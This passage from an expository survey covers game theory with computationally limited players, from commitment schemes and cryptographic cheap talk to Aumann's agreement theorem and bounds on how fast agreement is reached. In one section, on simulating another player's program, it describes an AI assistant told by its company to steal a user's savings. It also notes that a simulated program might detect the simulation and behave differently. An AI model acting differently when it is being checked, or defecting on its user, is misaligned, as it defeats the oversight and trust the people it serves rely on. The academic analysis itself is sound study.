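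Neither measure depends on payoffs, so neither gives the value of a computation. A million unpredictable bits may be worth nothing to a player, but learning whether N is composite, which is a single bit, is worth 46.5 cents to Alice. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies epiplexity to simulated market crises, from which a risk model can learn even if the simulator is deterministic. If the learner also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can fall sharply, because she no longer has to discover the structure. She might still pay a great deal for that code, just as the player with the safe would pay for 20 digits of the combination.

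## What changes when one player can compute what another cannot?

Ordinary information can hurt a player if her rivals know that she has it. When players can be uncertain about mathematics, being able to do a calculation can hurt her too.

Suppose a remote digit of π decides who gets $100. Alice gets the money if the digit is even, and Bob gets it if the digit is odd. Each values an amount of money at its square root, so $100 is worth 10 and $50 is worth about 7.07. Beforehand, each decides separately whether to sign an agreement to split the money equally, which takes effect only if both sign.

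In the standard model, the digit is common knowledge and there is no deal, because the winner gets 10 by refusing and only 7.07 by signing. If neither player can compute the digit and both think even and odd equally likely, refusing is worth 5 on average and signing 7.07, so both can gain by signing.

Now suppose that only Alice can compute the digit, that doing so lowers her utility by k, and that Bob can't see whether she has done it. If she computes it, she signs only when it is odd. The first number in each cell is Alice's expected payoff:

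| Alice | Bob signs | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Signs without computing | 7.07, 7.07 | 5, 5 |
| Computes, and signs only if she would lose | 8.54 − k, 3.54 | 5 − k, 5 |
| Refuses without computing | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

If Bob signs, computing the digit first raises Alice's payoff by about 1.46 before costs (calculated from the unrounded figures). It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to sign without computing only if k is at least about 1.46.

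For smaller k, there is an equilibrium in which both choose at random. Let p be the probability that Alice computes and s the probability that Bob signs. Bob must be indifferent between signing and refusing:

7.07(1 − p) + 3.54p = 5, so p ≈ 0.59.

Alice must be indifferent between computing and signing blindly. Computing gains her 1.46 if Bob signs and nothing if he refuses, so 1.46s = k, where s is the probability that Bob signs and k is the payoff she gives up to compute. At k = 0.5, s is about 0.34. Alice's expected payoff is then about 5.71 and Bob's is 5.

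When computing gets easier, Bob signs less often, while Alice computes as often as before because p doesn't depend on k. Alice's payoff in this equilibrium is about 5 + 1.41k, so it falls toward 5 as k falls toward zero. Easier computation can therefore hurt both players, including the one who computes. Alice would gain if she could prove to Bob that she hadn't had time to find the digit, or if they picked a digit harder to compute.

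Refusing is also an equilibrium at every k. If Bob refuses, Alice gains nothing by signing, and the same holds for him.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect for ordinary information in 1971. If people learn who will suffer a loss before they can insure against it, they can no longer share the risk. Unlike in Hirshleifer's case, Bob has seen everything Alice has seen. Once the modeler adds an impossible world for the wrong answer, the game is an ordinary one with private information.

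### Hiding a choice in a hard problem

Players can also create a hard problem on purpose to hide information from each other. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) starts with a game in which player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails and seals her choice in an envelope. Player 2 then names heads or tails, and player 1 either opens the envelope or destroys it. She wins 1 from player 2 if she opens it and the choices differ, and otherwise she loses 1 to him.

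They can play without an envelope if player 1 uses a commitment scheme, a method of sending a message that fixes her choice without revealing it. One such scheme uses squares modulo n, like the zero-knowledge proof described earlier:

1. Player 1 multiplies two large secret primes to get n. She also picks a number x, which is a square modulo n if she chose heads and is not if she chose tails. A quick test can show that about half of all numbers are not squares, so she uses only numbers that pass it.
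2. She sends n and x to player 2, who names heads or tails.
3. To open the commitment, she sends him the two primes. He can then easily check whether x is a square.

With n = 77, for example, Player 1 could send 15 for heads, since 13² = 169 leaves remainder 15 when divided by 77. She could send 6 for tails, since it passes the quick test but isn't a square modulo 77. Player 2 would immediately see that 77 = 7 × 11 and use the factors to work out her choice. If the primes have several hundred digits, nobody knows a practical way for him to do so.

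A commitment scheme must be binding, so that player 1 can't open a commitment to heads as tails, and hiding, so that player 2 can't tell a commitment to heads from one to tails. Here x either is a square or isn't, so the scheme is binding however much computing power player 1 has. But for the same reason, the message completely determines her choice, and only the difficulty of the calculation hides it from player 2.

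In standard theory, player 2 therefore knows player 1's choice as soon as he reads n and x, so he always matches it and player 1 always loses 1. With the envelope, both would choose at random and average 0. The commitment scheme gives players with limited computing power almost the same result.

To state this precisely, Halpern and colleagues replace the single game with an endless sequence of games that use longer and longer keys. They need a sequence because, for any fixed length, some program can open the commitment, for example by trying every factor. A program is again fast if its running time grows no faster than a power of n, here the key length. Two kinds of message are computationally indistinguishable if every fast program has at most a negligible advantage over guessing when telling them apart. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ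 as n grows.

The games with commitments represent the envelope game if they meet three conditions. They must have the same players, moving in the same order, with corresponding outcomes and payoffs. Every envelope strategy must have a program that carries it out. If one player switches to another fast program, the result must be indistinguishable from something she could have achieved with envelopes.

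Halpern and colleagues derive a link between difficulty and information from this last requirement. If player 2 had a fast program that could tell commitments to heads from commitments to tails, he could name heads after one kind and tails after the other. No strategy in the envelope game can do this, because the envelope looks the same either way, so the requirement would fail. Therefore, if two histories are in the same cell in the envelope game, no fast program lets a player tell them apart in the version with commitments, even though he sees different numbers.

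A modeler can represent computational limits without impossible worlds by using an ordinary partition that groups together histories that fast programs cannot tell apart.

However, such a partition depends on the players' strategies. If player 1 takes her primes from a short list that player 2 knows, he can factor n and read her choice. Both may want this, for example if each gets 1 when their choices match and nothing otherwise. Player 1 can then choose heads or tails at random and use a key that player 2 knows, so he can match her every time. With a real envelope, they could always match only by agreeing on heads or tails in advance. The version with commitments therefore has equilibria that the envelope game lacks.

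Halpern and colleagues also have to adjust the definition of equilibrium, because there may be no best fast program. Player 2 might always do slightly better by spending a little longer trying to factor n. In a computational Nash equilibrium, a player can gain at most a negligible amount by switching to another fast program. Halpern and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of the envelope game gives a computational Nash equilibrium, and that the same is true of sequential equilibria.

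The primality bet raises a problem for the definition of sequential equilibrium, because for any particular n and x, some program just prints the right answer. Halpern and colleagues avoid this by averaging a program's payoff over all the messages player 2 can't tell apart, so a program with the right answer for one message built in gains almost nothing.

These results assume that secure commitment schemes exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. They also concern sufficiently long keys, so they don't determine how long a key must be to keep a secret from a particular player for an hour.

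### Replacing a trusted mediator

Two drivers, Alice and Bob, meet at a bridge with a single lane. Their payoffs are those of a well-known game called chicken:

| | Bob gives way | Bob goes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives way | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Alice goes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other gives way. In a third, each driver goes with probability 1/2 and gets an average payoff of 2.5.

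A trusted mediator can help the drivers do better. The mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash at random and tells each driver only their own move. If Alice hears "go", she knows that Bob will give way, so going earns her 5 instead of 4. If she hears "give way", Bob is equally likely to go or give way, so both moves are worth 2.5 to her and she has no reason to disobey. The same holds for Bob, and each driver averages 3⅓. This is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by disobeying a private recommendation.

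In 2000 Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed how two players can use cryptography to do without the mediator. In outline, their protocol would work as follows at the bridge:

1. Alice lists the three pairs of moves in random order. She encrypts each move separately and sends Bob the list.
2. Bob picks a pair at random, although he can't read it. He disguises the encryption of Alice's move so that she won't recognize which pair it came from. He also adds a random mask to his own move, and sends both back.
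3. Alice decrypts them. She can read her own move but sees only a masked version of Bob's, which she returns to him.
4. Bob removes the mask and reads his move.

Alice and Bob use zero-knowledge proofs to show each other that they are following the rules. If Bob had unlimited computing power, he could decrypt the list in step 2 and always pick the pair in which he goes, so Alice would have no reason to take part. Imre Bárány had shown that four or more players can replace the mediator with conversation even if their computing power is unlimited, but with two players this works only if decryption is hard.

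Urbano and Vila (2002), in *Computational Complexity and Communication*, make a similar claim for every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game with rational payoffs. They aim to make profitable deviations too complicated to compute, so that the players' computational limits help them coordinate. In *Computationally restricted unmediated talk under incomplete information* (2004), they extend the approach to players with private information. Teague's *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games* (2008) is a published comment on the 2002 paper, so Dodis and colleagues' protocol is the safer example.

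After step 3 Alice knows her own move, and if she doesn't like it, she could still refuse to send Bob his. Dodis and colleagues deter this by having the other player punish the cheat, holding her to the lowest payoff he can force on her. This works well at the bridge, because Bob can punish Alice by going. She then gets at most 1, and if she gives way, going is also Bob's best move.

In other games the harshest punishment hurts the punisher too. Suppose each driver could also wreck the other's car, at some harm to themselves. Bob might threaten to do this if Alice cheats, but once she has cheated, he would gain nothing by doing it. The protocol is still a Nash equilibrium, since nobody cheats and the threat is never tested, but Alice has no good reason to believe Bob would carry out the threat.

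Ronen Gradwohl, Noam Livne and Alon Rosen addressed this in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, with a version of the protocol that avoids empty threats for some correlated equilibria. Halpern and colleagues use a commitment scheme to do something similar, including for games with more than two players. Their method works for correlated equilibria that are mixtures of Nash equilibria. At the bridge, they could use it to decide fairly who goes:

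1. Alice commits to 0 or 1, chosen at random.
2. Bob announces 0 or 1, also at random.
3. Alice opens her commitment. If the sum is even, she goes and Bob gives way, and if it is odd, Bob goes.
4. If she refuses to open it, Bob goes and she gives way.

The punishment in step 4 is a Nash equilibrium, so neither driver wants to depart from it. Alice gains nothing by refusing to open the commitment, because refusing gives her 1 and opening it gives her at least 1. Each driver averages 3, which is more than 2.5 but less than the mediator's 3⅓. No mixture of Nash equilibria can give both drivers 3⅓, because their payoffs total at most 6 in each equilibrium.

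Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen prove in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats. So although computational limits can hide information as well as a mediator does, they can't always ensure that the players finish the protocol.

### Serves that only look random

A tennis player should serve unpredictably to the left and right. Halpern and Pass cite a 2001 study by Mark Walker and John Wooders, who found that even professionals tend to switch sides too often for their choices to be independent. Halpern and Pass suggest that this may be good enough if the receiver would have to work too hard to exploit the pattern.

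The model is a machine game in which a server makes ℓ serves to a receiver. On each serve, the receiver guesses left or right, or doesn't guess. A correct guess gives him 1 point and takes 1 from the server, and a wrong guess does the opposite. If he doesn't guess, both get 0. The server gets a large penalty if she tosses more than a fixed number of coins, which is much smaller than ℓ. The receiver gets a small penalty if he ever guesses, and a large one if his program exceeds a limit on its size and running time.

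The server can't toss a coin for every serve, so she uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a few coin tosses into a long list of serves. If the generator is good enough, no program within the receiver's limit can predict the next serve with a probability greater than ½ + ε, even after seeing all the earlier ones. Guessing then gains him at most 2ε points per serve. With 1,000 serves and ε = 0.0001, this comes to 0.2 points in total. Halpern and Pass set the small penalty at εℓ + 1, which here is 1.1, so he does better not to guess. (In general, this penalty is enough as long as εℓ is at most 1.)

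A receiver with unlimited computing power could do far better. If the server tossed 100 coins, the receiver could list all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of serves the tosses could produce and cross out those that didn't match her serves so far. After little more than 100 serves, only one sequence would usually be left, and he would win a point on almost every remaining serve.

The equilibrium has a familiar weakness. If the receiver never guesses, the server gets 0 whatever she does, so she gains nothing by running the generator. The equilibrium still requires her to run it, because otherwise he would start guessing.

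The model also explains good imitations of randomness better than it explains switching too often. If a server switched sides 55 percent of the time, a receiver who always guessed "the other side" would gain 0.1 points per serve with almost no calculation. To explain why receivers don't exploit such a pattern, we would have to assume that even remembering the last serve distracts them enough to lose more than 0.1 points per serve. Halpern and Pass think it plausible that such effort distracts a player, but they don't measure the effect.

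### Working out what a rival will bid

The players in the tennis game computed things about each other because their interests were opposed. Bidders in some auctions seem not to need to do this. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to her should bid that amount whatever the others do, so she doesn't need to know their valuations.

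This is no longer true if she has to compute her own valuation. For example, a delivery contract may be worth a lot to a firm or nothing, depending on the best routes for its trucks, which can be very hard to find. Halpern and Pass mention a growing literature on such bidders, including work by Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm from 2000 and 2001. Larson and Sandholm treat each step of computation as a move in the game, alongside the bids. A deliberation equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so each player's choice of what to compute, and what to bid afterward, must be best given the others' choices.

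Two constructed examples show how this changes the auction. In the first, the contract is worth either 0 or 100 to Alice, with equal probability, and it would cost her 12 to compute which. It is worth either 40 or 200 to Bob, who already knows which and bids that amount. Alice thinks Bob's two values are equally likely, but she can find out which is correct for only 2, because a rough look at his depots is enough.

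| Alice's plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Compute nothing and bid her average value, 50 | 5 |
| Compute her own value and bid it | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Work out Bob's value, and compute her own only if his is 40 | 15 − 6 − 2 = 7 |

The 15 comes from the one case in four in which the contract is worth 100 to Alice and 40 to Bob, so she gains 60. Her value matters only if Bob's is 40, since she can't profitably outbid him at 200. By checking his value first, she avoids the cost of computing hers in half the cases. Alice has no better plan, and Bob can't do better than bid his value, so they are in a deliberation equilibrium. If computation were free, Alice would compute her own value and ignore Bob's.

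A bidder should estimate a rival's valuation when doing so takes little computation and is likely to show that calculating her own would be pointless.

In the second example, the contract is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to each firm, independently of its value to the other. Each firm can compute only its own value, at a cost of 10. If Bob doesn't compute, he bids 50. Alice then gains 25 on average before the cost of computing, because half the time she gets a contract worth 100 for 50. She nets 15, whereas she would gain nothing on average if she also bid 50 without computing.

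If Bob computes, he bids either 0 or 100. Alice can then bid 50 without computing. She wins whenever he bids 0 and pays nothing for a contract worth 50 on average, so her expected payoff is 25. Computing first would bring her the same 25, less the 10 it costs. So if the firms don't randomize over whether to compute, exactly one of them computes in equilibrium, and each would prefer that the other do it.

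### Running the other player's program

If the other player is a program, a player may be able to find out what it will do by running it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, treat this as an observation that one player can pay for. Their main example has Alice deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each make $25,000. But Bobble may have instructed it to steal everything. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

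| Alice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulates it, and trusts it only if it cooperates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation there is no cooperation in equilibrium. If Alice trusted the AI, Bobble would tell it to defect, so she walks out.

If Alice can simulate Bobble, there is an equilibrium in which she never walks out without simulating first. If she trusts Bobble without simulating with probability t and simulates otherwise, Bobble expects 150t from defecting and 25 from cooperating, in thousands of dollars. These are equal when t = 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6. If Bobble defects with probability d, simulating saves Alice 100d on average compared with trusting and costs 7, so she is indifferent when d = 0.07. She then averages $16,250 and Bobble averages $25,000. The old outcome, in which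 Alice walks out, is also still an equilibrium, because even simulating isn't worth the money if Bobble defects with probability at least 0.72.

Kovařík and colleagues show that if a player simulates only some of the time, the value of the information must equal its cost, since otherwise she would always simulate or never simulate. Likewise, Bob signed just often enough to make computing the digit of π worth its cost, k, to Alice. In both games, a lower cost changes how the other player behaves but not how often Alice computes. At a simulation cost of c, the AI defects with probability c/100, and Alice still simulates five times in six.

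But here cheaper computation helps Alice, whose payoff of 25 − 1.25c rises as c falls, while Bobble still gets 25. In the earlier example, the digit Alice could compute was already fixed, so finding it could only spoil the insurance. Here she computes what the AI will do, which is up to Bobble, and Bobble has a reason to make the AI cooperate because Alice may simulate it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players in a class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player.

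In their model, simulation reveals the exact action of the AI, Bobble, even if it chooses at random. If Alice could learn only the probability of defection, she would be willing to trust Bobble when that probability was at most 20 percent, where her expected gain is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0. Bobble would therefore defect at least 20 percent of the time, leaving her nothing to gain from trusting it and no reason to pay for the simulation. In a 2024 follow-up, Kovařík and three coauthors found that this weaker simulation no longer helps in every game of trust.

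Exact simulation can also do harm. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, the row player is the one who can simulate:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the column player whatever the row player does, so without simulation he plays Left, she plays Down, and she gets 2. If he expects her to simulate him and see his move before choosing, he prefers Right. Her best reply is Up, which gives her 1 and him 2. When simulation is free, this outcome is a second equilibrium. If simulating lowers her payoff by a small amount c, there is an equilibrium in which he almost always plays Right, she simulates half the time, and her payoff is 1 − c/2. Refusing to simulate doesn't help her if he has already chosen Right.

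In another example, one player's ability to compute more leaves both worse off. She proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. Her partner would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If she guesses it, she ends up with 200 and he with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail, for a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she would not try, and he can safely accept. But if she could simulate how he picks his password with little computation, she would find it and steal the money. Expecting this, he turns her down, and both get nothing.

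Simulation also requires that Alice run the same program that will later act for Bobble, and that the program either can't detect that it is being simulated or can't behave differently when it is. Kovařík and colleagues note that the other player might supply fake code or change the code afterward.

If both players can simulate and each player's program begins by running the other's, neither program ever finishes. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a program that avoids this problem in the prisoner's dilemma. With probability 1 percent it cooperates without simulating, and otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that choice. With the earlier payoffs, both players get 3. A player who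 submitted a program that always defects would get only 1.03 on average, because the opponent would copy the defection 99 percent of the time. The analysis ignores the computation needed to run the programs, although each chain is about 100 programs deep on average.

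## Must players with the same evidence agree?

When only Alice could compute the digit of π, she and Bob had the same evidence but different beliefs. This cannot happen in the standard model, because players with a common prior and the same evidence assign the same probability to every event. In 1976 Aumann proved that players with a common prior must agree even if they have seen different things, as long as their probabilities are common knowledge.

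People often disagree after long discussions, so some assumption of the theorem must fail for them. Critics have mostly blamed the common prior. But the theorem also assumes that players can do every relevant calculation and that this is common knowledge, so disagreements might instead come from calculations that someone hasn't done.

### The agreement theorem

Suppose two players have a common prior. If it is common knowledge that player 1 gives an event A probability p and player 2 gives it probability q, then p = q. The proof uses the merged cell that contains the true state, here called M:

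1. Player 1's probability is common knowledge, so it is p at every state in M.
2. M consists of whole cells of player 1. For each such cell C, Pr(A and C) = p × Pr(C).
3. Adding these equations gives Pr(A and M) = p × Pr(M), so Pr(A | M) = p.
4. The same argument for player 2 gives Pr(A | M) = q. Therefore p = q.

Neither player needs to know what the other has seen.

Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach extended the theorem from probabilities to decisions. They assumed that if a player would take the same action in either of two separate cells, she would also take it knowing only that the state was in one of the two. This is a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which he illustrated with a businessman who would buy a property whichever party won an election, and so buys it before knowing the winner. *Uncommon Knowledge* describes a case where this reasoning fails. If the businessman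 knew which party had won, he would bet on it with a bookmaker who charges a small fee. He shouldn't bet without knowing, because at the bookmaker's odds he expects only to lose the fee. One could reply that betting on one party and betting on the other are different actions, so it is controversial whether the example affects the formal principle.

### Exchanging estimates

In Aumann's example (four equally likely states, with A true in α and δ), player 1's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and player 2's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. In α, their probabilities for A are 1/2 and 1/3, which the theorem allows because player 2's is not common knowledge. Now suppose the true state is α and they take turns announcing their probabilities:

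1. Player 1 says 1/2. She would have said this in any state, so player 2 learns nothing.
2. Player 2 says 1/3. He would have said 1 in δ, so this rules out δ. Player 1 had already ruled it out, but if the state were γ, she would now know that, and her probability would fall to 0.
3. Player 1 says 1/2 again. Player 2 can now rule out γ, because in γ she would have said 0. Only α and β remain, so his probability rises to 1/2.

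Player 1 says the same thing twice, and only the second time does it change player 2's mind.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such an exchange always ends in agreement if there are finitely many states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). As long as the players' estimates differ, continuing the exchange must eventually split one of their cells. Players never forget what they have heard, so the pieces never rejoin, and a finite set can be split only a limited number of times.

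Players may agree without using all their evidence. Suppose Alice sees one coin toss, Bob sees another, and they want to know whether the results match. Whatever they see, each puts the probability of a match at 1/2, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. If they had shared their results, they would have known the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question the conditions under which the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

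A related result is that players with a common prior will not make speculative trades if their rationality is common knowledge. For example, if Alice offers to sell Bob a stock for $50 only to make a profit, Bob should suspect that she knows it is worth less.

### Four ways to agree to disagree

Some theorists argue that if rational people openly disagree, they must have different priors. Lederman challenges this with four counterexamples in which people share a prior but have different probabilities, and those probabilities are common knowledge. He requires the theorem's assumptions to hold only at the actual state, so they need not be common knowledge.

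| People | Their probabilities | True in the actual state, but not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Leo and Ulrich | 2/3 and 1/2 | Which prior they share |
| Arnheim and Diotima | 1/3 and 1/2 | That both update correctly |
| Clarisse and Walter | 1/2 and 5/8 | That they know what they know |
| Two unnamed agents | 1 and, for example, 1/2 | That neither has a false belief |

Leo and Ulrich have the same prior as each other in every state, X in states 1 to 4 and Y in states 5 to 7. Leo's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, and Ulrich's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. The event in question is {1, 3, 7}.

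| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior X, in twentieths | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Prior Y, in twelfths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In state 1, Leo's probability is (2 + 4)/9 = 2/3 and Ulrich's is 2/4 = 1/2. Each would have the same probability in every other state as he has in state 1, so both probabilities are common knowledge. Both players also know in state 1 that they have prior X. But Leo can't rule out state 3, where Ulrich would not know which prior they had.

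Someone could be unsure of their own prior. In *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*, another chapter of his dissertation, Lederman points out that most people don't know at what odds they would bet on an election. Finding out takes time and effort, so it may be sensible not to.

The example of Arnheim and Diotima is closest to a failure of calculation. They share a prior that makes six states equally likely, and they know which prior it is. Arnheim's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and Diotima's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Arnheim assigns the event {1, 6} probability 1/3 in either of his cells. Diotima assigns it 1/2 in her first cell. In her second she should assign it 1/4, but she updates wrongly and again gets 1/2. If the actual state is 1, neither has made a mistake. They still disagree openly, because Arnheim can't rule out state 3, where Diotima would have updated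 wrongly.

The exchange between players 1 and 2 can stall in the same way if we change it slightly. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that player 1 is someone who never works out what player 2's announcements imply. In γ, such a player would keep saying 1/2. When player 2 hears 1/2 for the second time, he can't rule out γ, but it is now only half as likely as α or β. His probability for A becomes

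1/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.4,

and it stays there however long they talk. In α, player 1 has no inference to miss, so 1/2 is the right answer for her. Player 2 can't fully trust it, because she would also say 1/2 if she had failed to do a calculation in γ.

In the third example, Clarisse looks at a rectangle from a distance and can't detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. The experimenters roll an eight-sided die. For six of the sides, they show her one of these rectangles (in centimeters): 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 or 11.5 × 11. The other two sides stand for 10 × 10 and 10.5 × 10.5, and for either of them she sees a card saying that the rectangle is one of those two. Walter knows all this but doesn't see the die, the rectangle or the card.

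Four of the sizes are extreme (all except 10.5 × 10.5 and 11 × 10.5), and five of the eight outcomes have one of these sizes, so Walter gives "the size is extreme" probability 5/8. Clarisse always gives it 1/2. For example, if she sees the 10 × 10 rectangle, she can't rule out 10.5 × 10.5. If she sees the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle, she can't rule out three others, two of which are extreme.

The proof of Aumann's theorem fails here because it adds up the probabilities of the sets of outcomes that Clarisse can't rule out, and these sets overlap, so some outcomes are counted more than once. When she sees 10 × 10, she knows that the rectangle isn't 11 × 10.5. She doesn't know that she knows this, because the rectangle might be 10.5 × 10.5 for all she can tell, and in that case she couldn't rule out 11 × 10.5. If the experimenters actually show her the card, her own knowledge has no such gap, but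 she and Walter still disagree because he doesn't know that she saw a card.

The last example has only two states, wet and dry. One agent is certain that it is dry whatever the weather, and the other thinks both are possible. If it is in fact dry, neither has a false belief, but the second agent thinks the first might have one.

Lederman admits that the first two examples feel artificial. Their numbers have to give each person the same probability in every state, since otherwise announcing that probability would reveal information. So we can't infer from the examples how often people disagree for these reasons, but they show that open disagreement does not prove that people have different priors.

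### Disagreeing about a calculation

Lederman's people are logically omniscient, so his model doesn't explain why Diotima would get her sum wrong. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) considers two agents who want to follow the laws of probability with a common prior but can't do all the computation this requires.

Players can disagree about the result of a calculation, as a simplified case shows. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice puts the chance of rain at 70 percent and Bob puts it at 50 percent. By the proof of Aumann's theorem, the correct average over the merged cell M is a single number, Pr(rain | M), which follows from their common prior. If it is 70 percent, Bob's estimates are 20 points too low on average; if it is 50 percent, Alice's are 20 points too high; and if it is 60 percent, each is off by 10 points. They have to calculate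 this number from the prior, because it averages over every state in M and more observations of the weather won't reveal its value.

Hanson's theorem is about agents who agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily checked consistency conditions. They can agree to disagree about something only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error that is the same in every state. Their disagreement is therefore not fundamentally about differing information. Hanson keeps the common prior as the standard his agents aim for, but drops logical omniscience. As Aaronson points out, the theorem doesn't show how the agents could settle their disagreement. Logical induction can estimate the results of unfinished calculations, but its guarantees hold only in the long run.

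*Fact-Free Learning* (2005), by Enriqueta Aragones, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, describes a more familiar kind of disagreement, in which people can learn something from facts they already have. In one example, Bob changes Anne's mind about the danger of a war by asking her to think of wars between two democracies. She already knew the history but hadn't noticed that such wars are rare.

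They explain this with a result about regression, a standard method of predicting one variable from others. Suppose we have data on many variables and want to find a few that together predict an outcome well. The usual measure of success, R², is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors account for. Deciding whether some set of at most k predictors reaches a given R² is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed set is easy to check. With 100 variables, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten. A computer that tested a million sets per second would need about 200 days to test them all, while checking a single set takes a moment.

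Two people with the same data may therefore find different sets of predictors and make different forecasts. If Alice's set fits better, the disagreement may end once she shows it to Bob, because he can easily check it. The disagreement may persist if both sets fit equally well, or if one is simpler and the other more accurate. This explanation requires only that people are not logically omniscient, not that they have different priors.

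### How long agreement takes

Players might have to exchange estimates for an unreasonably long time before they agree. Three papers put limits on the length of the exchange: Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005); *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) by Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth; and Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

| | Is there a common prior? | Do players know one another's partitions? | Can players with limited computation take part? |
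|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Yes | Yes | Yes, but at enormous cost |
| Collina and colleagues | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Nayebi | Not at the start | Yes | Yes, but at enormous cost |

Aaronson considers two players who take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. They count as agreeing if their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, judged by their common prior. He proves that they reach this point after at most

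1/(δε²)

messages. To agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, they need at most 64, however much evidence they have.

Let x be the estimate Alice announces and y Bob's estimate after he hears it. Bob now has his own evidence as well as Alice's estimate, so in the cases where she announces x, the average of y is x. It follows that

E[y²] = E[x²] + E[(y − x)²].

If they still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is greater than δε², so each message raises the average square by more than that amount. The numbers are between 0 and 1, so their average square is at most 1, and this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

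The players can say just "high", "medium" or "low" instead of sending exact numbers, comparing their estimates with that of an outsider who had heard only the conversation. This increases the bound by a constant factor.

The same reasoning shows how much such conversations differ from ordinary ones. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice replies with 90 percent. She should expect his next estimate to be 90 percent on average. It might be 85 or 95, but she can't predict whether it will be higher or lower than hers.

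So far the players have had unlimited computing power. Aaronson then limits them to working out the quantity in any given state and drawing random states from those either player might consider possible at the start. To interpret a message, Alice draws states that fit her evidence. For each, she draws states that Bob would consider possible, and for each of those, states that he would think she might consider possible, adding one layer for every message. The players also add a little random noise to their estimates, so that small errors don't noticeably change what they say. With enough samples, even a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly tell their conversation from one between perfect reasoners.

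The amount of computation doesn't depend on how much evidence the players have, but it is still huge. If ε and δ are both 1/2, the conversation has at most 16 messages, but the method requires more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ random draws and evaluations. Aaronson admits this is impractical and hopes someone will find a better method. He still concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that the common prior is the assumption to give up. The bound on messages supports him, but his result for limited players shows only that agreement is possible in principle. Lederman's examples also suggest other explanations for disagreement, since Aaronson assumes that the players know each other's partitions and the common prior.

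Collina and colleagues avoid most of this computation by requiring players only to be calibrated, rather than to follow the laws of probability perfectly. Being calibrated roughly means that when a player says 70 percent, the event happens about 70 percent of the time. This must also hold within the cases where the other player has just said a particular number, such as 50 percent.

A player can check this against a record of past cases, without having a prior or knowing the other player's partition. Suppose that in many cases Bob says 50 percent, Alice then says 70 percent, and the event happens 70 percent of the time. Her average squared error is 0.04 lower than his. Each substantial disagreement therefore improves the estimates by at least some minimum amount, which limits how often they can disagree, much as in Aaronson's proof.

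The running time of the resulting protocols grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In one version, a player says only which action she would choose, and the number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/(εδ), however many dimensions the players' beliefs have. The method needs neither a common prior nor perfect reasoning, and the earlier theorems follow as special cases when players have both. But calibration is a property of many forecasts, so it doesn't guarantee agreement in a one-time dispute.

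Nayebi extends Aaronson's approach to N agents who must agree on M tasks, and applies it to people and AI systems. A task might be to judge how helpful or honest an AI system's answers are. The agents may start with different priors, but their partitions are common knowledge. They first exchange messages until their remaining beliefs are consistent with some common prior, and then continue as in Aaronson's protocol.

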